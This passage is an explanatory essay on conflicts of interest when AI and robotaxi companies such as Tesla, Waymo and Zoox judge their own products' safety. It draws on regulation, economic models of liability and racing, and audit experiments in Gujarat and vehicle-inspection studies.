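# Can companies that build AI and sell robots or self-driving vehicles be trusted to make them safe?

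## What the conflict of interest is and which companies have it

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. In the United States, the person who decides whether a robotaxi is safe enough to go into service usually works for the company that will collect the fares. Some of these companies write the driving software, build the car and run the taxi service. One of them, Tesla, also plans to sell humanoid robots.

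In *Independence and Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, gives a hypothetical example of a reviewer who must decide whether a nearly finished robotaxi may go onto public roads. The reviewer works for the head of engineering, who will collect a huge bonus if the approval comes on time and has promised to fire and replace anyone who withholds it. The chief executive is also under pressure, because the board will want a new one if a late launch delays the next round of funding. If the car is fairly safe but not quite safe enough, everyone in the chain does better if the reviewer approves it and any serious crash happens after the bonuses are paid. Koopman combined many pressures for illustration, but thinks a small fraction of them would be enough to compromise the reviewer's judgement.

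The reviewer faces a release decision, which is whether to put a machine or a new version of its software into public use. Companies made this decision roughly once per model for older kinds of cars, but they make it with every update for cars that get their driving software over the air. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving software at the end of September 2026, according to the Tencent journalist 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, so one approval can change how a very large number of cars behave.

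Death counts can't settle in advance whether a self-driving fleet is safe enough to approve. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) gives a rate of about 1.35 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US in 2022. Tesla told shareholders in December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million miles on their own, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). At the 2022 rate, 10 million miles of driving would result in about 0.14 deaths, so a fleet with no deaths over that distance could be safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. Whoever signs the approval has to rely on simulations, track tests and near misses instead. Competent engineers can weigh that evidence differently, so a preference for one outcome can easily influence the decision without being noticed.

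### A fact about a position

In medicine, where ties between doctors and drug companies are widespread, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of a secondary interest distorting someone's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest might be a patient's welfare, and the secondary one money or promotion. For a robotaxi, the primary interest is the safety of passengers and everyone else on the road, and the secondary interest is whatever the company and its staff gain by launching.

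By this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it affects anyone's decisions. The chapter describes the finding of a conflict as "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional", and it treats most secondary interests as legitimate. An honest engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a conflict of interest, and so does a company with an excellent safety record.

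People who are told they have a conflict of interest often ask to be judged by their actual decisions instead. The committee answers that outsiders can rarely see motives, that most of the people affected cannot assess the decision, and that the experts who can may only manage it after the damage is done. This applies fairly well to self-driving cars, since a cyclist at a junction cannot examine a car's neural network and never agreed to take part in its launch.

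The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a doctor has undertaken to put the patient first, while a carmaker is expected to pursue profit. Selling a product for profit is not usually called a conflict of interest. The term fits carmakers because American law also makes them responsible for judging whether their own products meet the rules.

### What the maker certifies

In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards. This is called self-certification. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve vehicles before sale. The manufacturer must use "reasonable care" in issuing the certificate, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). The European Union uses type approval, under which an authority verifies that a design complies before the company may market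 it. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, compares the two systems in its *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*.

In the United States, a company certifies that its vehicle meets federal standards, which cover things like lamps, tyres, seat belts and protection in a crash. ETSC lists European rules for automated lane keeping and for three uses of fully automated vehicles, but no American requirements for automated driving systems. A company that certifies a robotaxi in the United States therefore makes no declaration under the federal standards about how well the software drives. NHTSA can still investigate and seek a recall if the driving turns out to be defective, but that happens after release.

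Some states require more. As of July 2024, California's motor vehicle department would issue a driverless permit only after the manufacturer stated that it had tested the car and "reasonably determined" that it was safe to operate. The manufacturer still made that judgement itself, though the department could suspend the permit later.

A company can justify a release more fully with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It might claim that its car is safe enough for certain streets of one city in dry weather below a certain speed. It would then break that claim into smaller ones (the car detects pedestrians at night, it stops safely when a sensor fails) and attach test results to each. This is useful because someone else can check the argument and find the weak step. In July 2024 no level of American government required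 companies to make a safety case, which Brookings called the most glaring defect in the system.

The law also treats two kinds of driving software differently. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains the driver. An automated driving system drives without needing a human to watch the road. Tesla says in its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2025), that customers who use its assistance features are responsible for staying fully engaged, while its Robotaxi service, launched in June 2025, is meant to operate without their supervision. This difference affects the conflict of interest. With driver assistance, the company can blame an inattentive driver after a crash and rely on attentive drivers to catch some of the software's mistakes, but it can do neither when nobody is at the wheel.

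### Who builds the AI and who builds the machine

Companies in this business divide the work in three ways. The first is the integrated maker, which develops the AI, builds the machine it controls and sells or operates the result. Tesla is the clearest example. It trains the neural networks, designs the chips that run them, manufactures the cars and sells them directly to customers. On 3 September 2026 it put the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. Tesla itself certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla is also using what it has learned from cars to develop the humanoid robot Optimus, and its board is discussing a merger with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

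Zoox, which Amazon owns, also has its own robotaxi without a steering wheel. Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption from the standards and received one in July 2026, while Tesla declared that its car complied (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). The two companies are organised in much the same way but dealt with the regulator differently, so integration alone does not determine how a company behaves. Among robot makers, the Californian start-up Figure AI became integrated in early 2025, when it ended a collaboration with OpenAI and switched to its own AI models for its humanoids.

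Other developers put their AI into machines that another company builds. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, fits its system to cars from established manufacturers. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, announced in March 2025 that it would work with Apptronik, a Texan maker of humanoid robots. Although carmakers supply its vehicles, Waymo judges the safety of its own driving system and runs the taxi service that earns money from it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a system meant for a wide range of vehicle platforms, and a process in which Waymo determines when the system is ready and then monitors whether it performs as Waymo assumed when approving it.

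The third arrangement is the reverse, in which a hardware maker buys its AI from another company. Nissan announced in 2025 that its driver assistance would use software from Wayve, a London company, starting in the 2027 financial year. The buyer can refuse a poor system and require test results in the contract, a check that an integrated maker lacks. But the buyer also wants to sell cars, and it may understand the software less well than the supplier does. After a crash, each company has a reason to blame the other's part of the product.

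### What integration adds

Every manufacturer gains from selling what it makes, so most of the conflict described so far is not specific to AI. An integrated maker of AI-driven machines differs first in how much of the safety evidence it holds. Tesla uses data from its customers' cars to train its networks, writes almost all of its vehicle software, sends out the updates and repairs many of the cars in its own workshops. It also sells car insurance in 13 American states, using real-time data on how customers drive. In the traditional car industry, an independent dealer sees the repairs, an outside insurer sees the claims and a parts supplier keeps its own test results, so any of them might notice a bad pattern. An integrated maker holds many of those records itself and also decides how to interpret them.

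Outsiders do get some of this information. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report warranty claims, deaths and injuries, and certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, and many Tesla owners buy insurance from other companies. But when Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that he knew of "zero injuries" from the robotaxi fleet, he was giving them an unaudited company figure, as Modern Robotics & A.I. pointed out.

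The other difference, at least at Tesla, is money. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives 3.95 billion shares outstanding in mid-October 2026. At the closing price of $386.47 that 苏 reports for 21 October, Tesla was worth about $1.53 trillion. Its net profit for the third quarter was $787 million, and at that pace it would need some 485 years to earn its market value, so investors are paying for profits that they expect later. It is harder to say how much of the price depends on autonomy, because the quarter was weak, with profit down 43% and research spending up 69%, and Tesla also has a battery business. But Tesla tells investors that its future business depends on driver assistance, autonomous driving and the mass production of vehicles including the Cybercab. At the December meeting, Musk went further and forecast that Optimus, which has no revenue yet, could eventually bring in about 80% of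 Tesla's revenue and the Cybercab about 15%.

When a share price depends on a promise like that, postponing a release can cost the company more than a few months of fares, because investors may start to doubt the promise. This can influence employees even when no manager is pressuring them. Koopman gives the example of a reviewer who is free to say no, but holds stock options worth a few million dollars that become worthless if the company misses its date. Tesla says it emphasises stock ownership for its employees.

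An integrated company does not necessarily have this second problem. Zoox is integrated, but it is a small part of Amazon, so a bad year for robotaxis would barely affect Amazon's value. A start-up that builds only robots is at the other extreme, because it may have nothing else to offer investors in its next funding round.

### Two views of the same incentives

One argument for trusting these companies is that a crash hurts the maker as well as the victim. The American Automotive Policy Council, which speaks for American carmakers, argues that because manufacturers are responsible for compliance, they have an incentive to test with a margin well above the legal requirement. NHTSA can check any new vehicle, so a maker that only just meets the requirement risks failing.

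A company that builds both the AI and the vehicle arguably has a stronger incentive to make them safe, because it has no software supplier to blame. Tesla generally insures itself against product liability claims over its vehicles, so it pays damages from its own funds. It says that servicing its own cars lets it find and fix problems faster than manufacturers that rely on dealers, and it can repair many faults remotely. A fatal crash could also hurt the reputation of the whole product, which gives a company that wants more riders a strong reason to avoid one. Only 9% of Americans trusted self-driving cars in 2024, according to American Automobile Association surveys cited by Brookings.

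The Council is a lobby group with an interest in the conclusion, though that does not make the argument wrong. A more serious problem is that a safety margin has to be measured from a standard. A brake test has a required result, which a cautious engineer can aim to beat comfortably. The United States has no such federal standard for how well an automated system drives, so the company has to choose both the standard and the margin.

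Critics argue that nobody should judge their own work when money depends on the answer. Koopman states this as a general truth about safety and calls for technically competent reviewers who have no substantive incentive to reach a particular result. The essay offers an argument but no data. The argument is strong because the rewards for launching arrive on a known date, while a crash is uncertain and may come years later, when the people who approved the release have sold their shares or changed jobs. Managers can therefore benefit personally from releasing an unsafe product even when their company has a great deal to lose from it.

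Market reactions do little to settle the matter. Tesla's shares fell about 6% on 4 September 2026, the day after the Cybercab entered service. Stan attributes the fall to an update on the car that disappointed investors and to the federal audit. Investors were punishing a possible lapse in care if they were reacting to the audit, but if they were reacting to the update, they were punishing slow progress, which is the pressure Koopman worries about. Both sides accept that an unsafe release can be expensive, but they disagree about whether the expense is large enough, and falls soon enough on the people who decide, to outweigh what those people gain from launching early.

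## What economic models predict about a maker's investment in safety

In economic models, a company that cares only about profit removes a hazard when the harm it expects to pay for exceeds the cost of removal. Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage, so a 1% chance of a $10 million accident comes to $100,000. A company that would pay for 70% of this harm will spend up to $70,000 to prevent it. Society would gain from any fix that costs less than $100,000, but the company won't make the ones that cost more than $70,000.

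In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, mostly assume that companies seek only profit, because this gives a worst case. But they point out that the people who run and staff companies also care about what their products do to others.

### What lowers the share a company bears

If buyers know how dangerous each machine is, they pay less for the more dangerous ones, so every hazard left in a machine reduces the maker's revenue. In principle, a market of well-informed buyers therefore pushes companies towards safety even without lawsuits.

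Only people who buy the product can press its maker for safety by withholding their purchases. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen cars for a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. The maker of a robotaxi or a humanoid robot faces consequences for harming bystanders only through courts, regulators and damage to its reputation.

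Buyers may also be unable to judge safety. Airline passengers cannot evaluate flight software, and a neural network is even harder to inspect. Even well-informed buyers can give a firm the wrong incentive, according to *Product safety, contracts, and liability* (2020), an article in the RAND Journal of Economics. The firm chooses safety improvements to suit the buyer who is only just willing to buy, because that is the sale it might lose. A warehouse that would run a robot day and night has more accidents than one that barely wants a robot, but the reluctant warehouse has more influence on the design. The article argues that private contracts cannot correct this problem.

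Some firms are too small to pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a start-up's robot has a 1 in 10 chance of causing damage of 1,000, an expected harm of 100. If the start-up has assets of 300, it can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only 30. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount it expects to pay, depending on how insurers set their prices.

The maker's share of a loss also falls when someone else is partly to blame. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models roads on which a manufacturer chooses how good its cars' sensors are, human drivers choose how carefully to drive, and the law divides each loss according to fault. In the simulations, people may drive less carefully once they feel that the roads have become safer, so better sensors prevent fewer crashes than they would if everyone drove as carefully as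 before.

Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, model a monopoly that makes robots that run by themselves in some conditions and under human control in others, and that can injure third parties. If courts can verify the facts and award victims full compensation, the maker spends the efficient amount on upkeep such as software updates. This is true under strict liability, where the maker pays for harm regardless of fault, and under negligence, where it pays only if it fell short of a required standard of care. Its spending on research can still be too high or too low. Langlais and Li warn that existing law may fall well short of full compensation. A known limit in a robot's design may not count as the manufacturer's fault, and the human operator may be unable to follow the robot's rapid decisions, so a victim may recover nothing from either.

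### A worked example

Suppose a defect in a robot's AI causes expected harm of 100 and would cost 40 to remove. These invented numbers illustrate how the same defect can lead to different decisions.

| Who decides | Harm it expects to pay for | Cost of the fix to the decider | Does it fix the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated maker bearing 70% of the harm | 70 | 40 | Yes |
| AI supplier that splits the 70 equally with a robot maker | 35 | 40 | No |
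| Integrated maker bearing 70%, when the fix delays the launch | 70 | 40 + 50 = 90 | No |
| Integrated maker bearing all the harm, with the same delay | 100 | 90 | Yes |

The integrated maker fixes the defect in the first case because it saves 70 by spending 40. A separate supplier would save only 35, so it does nothing on its own. The robot maker would save the other 35, so both companies would gain if it contributed more than 5 but less than 35 towards the work. A contract to do this requires them to know about the defect in time and to agree on what would count as fixing it.

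In the third case, a delay also takes 50 off the integrated maker's market value. If the customers go to a rival, society doesn't lose that 50, because the money only changes hands. The fix still costs society 40 and prevents harm of 100. But if the delay keeps a vehicle that is safer than a human driver off the road, society loses part of the 50 too.

Full liability restores the incentive to fix the defect in this example only because the delay is fairly inexpensive. A maker bearing 70% of the harm will accept a delay that costs up to 30, and one bearing all of it will accept up to 60. If the delay costs more than 60, even a company that pays for every injury prefers to launch with the defect. This limit matters for a company whose share price depends on a launch, because a delay could lower its market value. One percent of Tesla's market value in October 2026 was about $15 billion, probably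 far more than it would pay in damages for any single crash. How strongly a fall in the share price affects the managers who decide depends on how the company pays them.

### Liability and the launch date

The example treats safety as a single decision, but a carmaker invests in safety over years and also chooses when to launch. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models both the investment over time and the timing of the launch for self-driving cars.

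In one economic model, a single company can develop a self-driving car, while competing manufacturers sell conventional cars at cost. At every moment the company chooses how much to spend on safety and, once the car is on sale, what price to charge. The spending adds to a stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero and loses 7% of its value each year. More knowledge means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns. The company launches the car as soon as it is safe enough for some people to buy it at a price that covers the company's costs.

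The model represents the law as one number, the fraction of accident damage that the company must pay whether or not it was at fault. Buyers bear the rest of the damage, but they ignore part of it because they have insurance or too little money to pay. If the fraction is zero, the company has the same liability as a conventional carmaker. Most of the model's other numbers come from American data, including 7.4 accident claims a year per 100 insured cars and average damage of about $39,200 per accident.

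Even with no extra liability, a maker of self-driving cars would invest in safety because people will pay more for a safer car. But it would launch early, when its cars still have 12 accidents a year per 100 vehicles, about 60% more than conventional cars.

Stricter liability delays the launch until the car is safer and leads to a safer car in the long run, but it slows safety improvements in between. Each improvement reduces the damages the company pays on every car it will sell, so it is worth more when sales are high. Liability raises the cost of each car, which postpones the launch and reduces sales, leaving fewer cars over which to spread the safety spending. Buyers who no longer pay for accidents themselves are also less willing to pay extra for a safer car. In the calibrated model, a company that faces no extra liability has the most safety knowledge during the first eight years. A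 company under the strictest rule that still leads to a launch, which makes it pay 29% of the damage, has the most only after 20 years.

If the company has to pay more than 29%, it never develops the car. Dawid and Muehlheusser had no direct data on the cost of safety investment and chose values that would produce some such cut-off, so the 29% figure is not an estimate of how much liability the real industry could survive.

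A negligence rule works better in the calibrated model. The company pays for all the damage if its car falls below a set safety standard, and for none of it otherwise. Since reaching the standard removes all liability at once, the company invests more in the early years to get there sooner. A minimum standard that bans sales until the car meets it has nearly the same effect. Both lead to a later launch than no rule, but the faster early progress outweighs the delay if the regulator chooses the standard well.

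"Better" here means higher total welfare, which includes buyers' enjoyment of the cars and benefits that arrive decades later. Under the paper's accident formula, the best negligence standard in the calibration corresponds to about 8.5 accidents a year per 100 cars. That is fewer than the 12 the company would choose for itself, but more than the 7.4 for conventional cars. Someone who thinks pedestrians should not face extra danger for the sake of later benefits would set a stricter standard and accept a later launch. A fixed standard also stops affecting safety once the company has met it, so long-run safety is the same as with no extra liability unless the standard is very high or the regulator keeps raising it.

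The model leaves out several things that matter for robotaxis. It has only one innovator, so no rival can take the market while that company waits. Everyone in the model, including buyers and courts, knows the car's accident rate. Buyers can run short of money, but the company can always pay what it owes. The remedy is also hard to apply in the United States at present, because it needs a standard for automated driving and the federal rules lack one.

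### When the AI comes from a supplier

The worked example suggested that a contract could solve the problem of the separate supplier. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines when it would. In Tsoy's setup, one provider of a large language model sells access to several competing firms, which use it in their own products. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then add safety training of their own before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, through lost reputation or penalties, and become rarer as safety data grows.

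The supplier may invest less in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits, because it spends the money before it bargains over the fee. By then, the firms it supplies have no reason to reimburse it in full, so the companies share the gain according to their bargaining power. In the worked example, the fix saves the two companies a total of 70. If the supplier first pays 40 for the fix and they then split the saving equally, the supplier gets back only 35 and loses 5. This result holds even if the law makes the robot maker pay for all 70 of the harm, because the supplier can still bargain for half of the saving through a higher fee.

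Tsoy reaches the same conclusion about the law in an extension of the model. If a regulator only divides existing liability between the provider and the firms, the fees adjust and nobody's investment changes. Who is legally liable therefore matters less than whether the companies agree on payment before the work begins. Adding new liability can raise investment, but it also reduces the profits that make investment worthwhile.

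In the model, competing firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs, which helps it take customers from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch between firms. With five firms whose products are halfway along the model's scale of similarity, a small cost saving is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. More competition doesn't always produce more safety, however, because additional rivals also reduce the profits that pay for it.

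As long as the firms do their own safety training, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out. The provider's low investment then raises the cost of safety but doesn't reduce the final level of safety. A robot maker could do the same only if it could retrain or restrict the AI it buys. Otherwise, the supplier's shortfall remains in the finished robot.

That last step is an inference, as is any application of this model to robots. Tsoy covers low-impact errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model also assumes that accidents decline smoothly as safety data grows. A robot's rare but severe failures may not follow that pattern, and some come from motors, batteries or brakes, which more training data will not improve.

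Economists disagree about what happens when a regulator sets rules for only one of the companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general AI developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's system to a particular use. In this model, a weak safety rule for the specialist alone can make the product less safe than no rule. Suitable standards for both companies act as a commitment and can improve both safety and performance. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The danger is not established, but a regulator should be cautious about placing weak requirements on robot makers while exempting their AI suppliers.

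### The case for and against integration

In these models, integration has some advantages. An integrated maker counts the whole saving of 70 when it considers the fix, and no other company can take half of the gain after it has paid. It can correct a fault in either the AI or the machine, whichever is cheaper to change. A regulator's rule for the finished product also applies to the AI developer, because the developer and the manufacturer are the same company.

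Integration also has drawbacks. In Tsoy's model, a provider's safety work improves the products of every firm it serves, so its reward grows with the number of customers. A supplier to ten robot makers can spread the cost of an improvement across all of them, while an integrated maker can spread it only across its own machines. This matters less for Tesla, which has a very large fleet, than for a start-up with a few hundred robots. Integration also means there is no separate robot maker that could refuse a bad system.

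A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the company knows how dangerous its product is. Suppose engineers under pressure to launch convince themselves that the expected harm is 50 when it is really 100. The integrated maker then expects to pay 35, which is less than the 40 it would cost to fix the defect, so it leaves the defect in place. It will actually pay 70 on average, so fixing the defect would have saved it money. Higher liability helps only partly, because the company applies the higher percentage to the same wrong estimate. A separate robot maker that tested the AI for itself might have caught the error. The models therefore support integration most strongly where the danger is easy to measure, and they are little help in assessing the biased judgement that critics of self-review worry about most.

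### When being first is worth the risk

When a maker has rivals, how much it loses by a delay depends on what they do in the meantime. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives exact conditions under which this competition makes skipping precautions profitable. In its model, two developers race over many rounds towards a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a reckless one moves at a higher speed, s. A reckless winner risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

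If the prize is large compared with earnings along the way, those earnings can be ignored. A careful developer then gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against another reckless one. Both of the reckless developer's amounts are multiplied by s, because it arrives sooner, and by its chance of avoiding disaster. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless, caution has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

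At a speed of 1.5, this threshold is 78%. When the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% at this speed, both developers are better off if both are careful. Between 33% and 78%, each therefore has a reason to skip precautions even though both are worse off when they do. Below 33%, the two developers do better overall if both are reckless, but this calculation includes only their own gains, not the harm to anyone they injure.

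The size of the prize matters a great deal. If we remove the prize from the same equations and assume that precautions cost almost nothing, taking them is worthwhile once the probability of disaster exceeds about 18%.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar game, in which an unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps and a safe choice 1 step. Players who always chose the unsafe option and won or tied faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a setback, depending on their group. With a large enough prize, the formula above predicts caution at 90% but not at 60%. The researchers also expected less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In later, exploratory analyses of 338 players, people were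 more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This fits the idea that rivals push each other to take risks, but the pattern needs to be tested in a new experiment, and the players were not executives whose companies were at stake.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons AI laboratories race. One is the contest for commercial leadership. The other is a shared hazard: a catastrophe caused by one laboratory would ruin them all, but each counts only its own part of the loss. In an illustrative calibration with three laboratories, removing the contest first closes 69% to over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and following a common rule on speed. Removing the contest closes less of the gap if the shared hazard is removed first. Robotaxi companies face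 milder versions of both problems, since they compete to reach the market first and one company's fatal crash can turn the public against all of them. If the analogy holds, making each company pay for its own crashes deals with the harm but does not reduce the reward for arriving first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms facing a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. The firms hold back out of self-interest if the danger is great enough and race if it is low. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a product. A robotaxi crash is unlikely to destroy the whole industry, so fear of a common disaster probably does little to restrain robotaxi companies.

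### Robotaxis and humanoids

None of these race models uses data on robotaxis or humanoids, so readers must judge whether the models' conditions hold. For robotaxis, the most doubtful condition is the prize for being first. Passengers can switch apps easily, and success in one city does not automatically carry over to the next. Tesla entered after Waymo had begun carrying passengers, so being first did not keep competitors out. Askell and colleagues list advantages that a leader might keep, such as data, skilled staff and customers who find it hard to switch. They also cite research supporting the view that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer regulations.

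However, investors can also give a company a reason to hurry. A company like Tesla, which investors value for profits it has yet to earn, may lose much of its market value if it falls behind schedule, even if several companies end up sharing the market.

Skipping precautions probably saves robotaxi companies a lot of time, because good evidence about rare crashes takes so long to collect. At the 2022 American death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 220 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than ordinary traffic. A company that launches on weaker evidence could be years ahead of one that waits. The risk of ruin is harder to judge. A regulator can suspend a permit after a serious crash, but a large company with other products would survive that, so its risk is surely far below 78%. If the prize is as large as investors seem to believe, the models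 predict that robotaxi companies will be tempted to skip precautions.

For humanoids, the prize looks larger compared with present earnings, since Tesla's Optimus, for example, earns nothing yet. But a humanoid maker, unlike a robotaxi company, can sell its first robots for work in areas closed to people, earning money while it collects the evidence it needs to let them work near people. Makers that can earn enough this way should be least tempted to skip precautions, and those that have promised investors a home robot by a certain date should be most tempted.

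## Experiments and statistics on inspectors and managers who gain from a favourable answer

The economic models are least useful when the people who judge a product misjudge or hide its danger. To find out how often that happens, researchers have looked for inspectors whose answers someone else could check. The strongest study, in the industrial state of Gujarat in western India, changed both who chose pollution auditors and who paid them.

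### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator an audit every year. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and files a report. When the study began, each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

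In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, using a sample of 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A randomly chosen half moved to the new system for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the measurements. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors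 received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The back-checks also made it possible to measure false reporting. Near the end of the second year, the colleges paid surprise visits to plants in both groups, and the auditors at the plants under the old system did not know that anyone might check their work. These are the approximate shares of readings within the legal limits, across all pollutants:

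| System | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, central payment, back-checks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old one, the auditors' errors were not just careless. For the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit, but auditors reported only 7%. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. A figure in that band keeps the customer out of trouble and is more believable than a very low one.

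Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the central fund paid it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing worse auditors with better ones.

The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. For one common measure of water pollution, the amount of oxygen that the waste uses up, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The estimate for air pollution was smaller and could be due to chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the plants that cut pollution most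 had started so far above the limits that they stayed over them. The estimated fall also depends a good deal on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, back-checks or accuracy bonuses each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably have failed alone. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in work even when someone checks a fifth of the readings. There is some evidence on the bonuses, because when they began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system but not at the other plants. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the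 start of that year could have caused the jump.

One objection is that the old system was too weak to be a fair comparison. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to carry out properly at a typical textile factory, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings. Part of the gain may come from paying auditors enough to do the work. But low fees do not explain why the errors favoured the plants, since auditors who invented readings could have chosen any numbers.

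The regulator was convinced. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat made random assignment of auditors a statewide rule in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom.

### Car inspectors who compete for customers

Vehicle testing offers far larger samples, though without random assignment. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules, and many of them also sell repairs. The state fixes the price of the test, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

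They analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. After accounting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, they found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra competitor, stations passed roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

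Busy districts differ from quiet ones in many ways, and their mechanics might be better at repairs. A comparison of older and newer cars makes this less likely. Cars from the 2001 model year onwards had to meet a stricter condition that makes it harder to fake a pass by erasing the car's stored fault codes. Honest repairs should have raised the pass rates of both groups, but each additional competitor raised the rate for older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones.

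The other comparison involves 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by city governments, universities and power companies. Nearby garages cannot take business from them, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours. They are the closest thing in this research to a company inspecting its own machines, and they were strict. Where there were no other stations nearby, they passed about 4.3 percentage points fewer vehicles than public garages did, with the same adjustments for age, model and mileage. Fleet vehicles may get more wear than their mileage suggests, so the gap does not prove that self-inspection is more honest. But it fits the idea that inspectors become lenient when a failed test loses them income, since a city that fails its own van only has to pay for the repair.

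When Sweden opened its roadworthiness tests to private firms in 2010, it barred them from any other business, so they could not pass a car in the hope of selling repairs later. They could compete on price. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million inspections from 2010 to 2015 and still found that stations with more competitors passed a larger share of cars. An earlier version, in Habte's *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018), estimates that one more competitor raised the pass rate by between 0.43 and 0.86 percentage points.

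That estimate compares each station with itself over time and uses changes in the local population to predict where new competitors will open. It is reliable only if population growth affects pass rates solely by bringing in competitors, which may not be true, because growing towns may also attract people with better cars. Even so, the Swedish result suggests that banning side businesses may not be enough, because the inspection fee itself can give a company a reason to please the customer.

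Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates that garages in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, far more than the number of competing garages nearby could explain.

### Bias without lying

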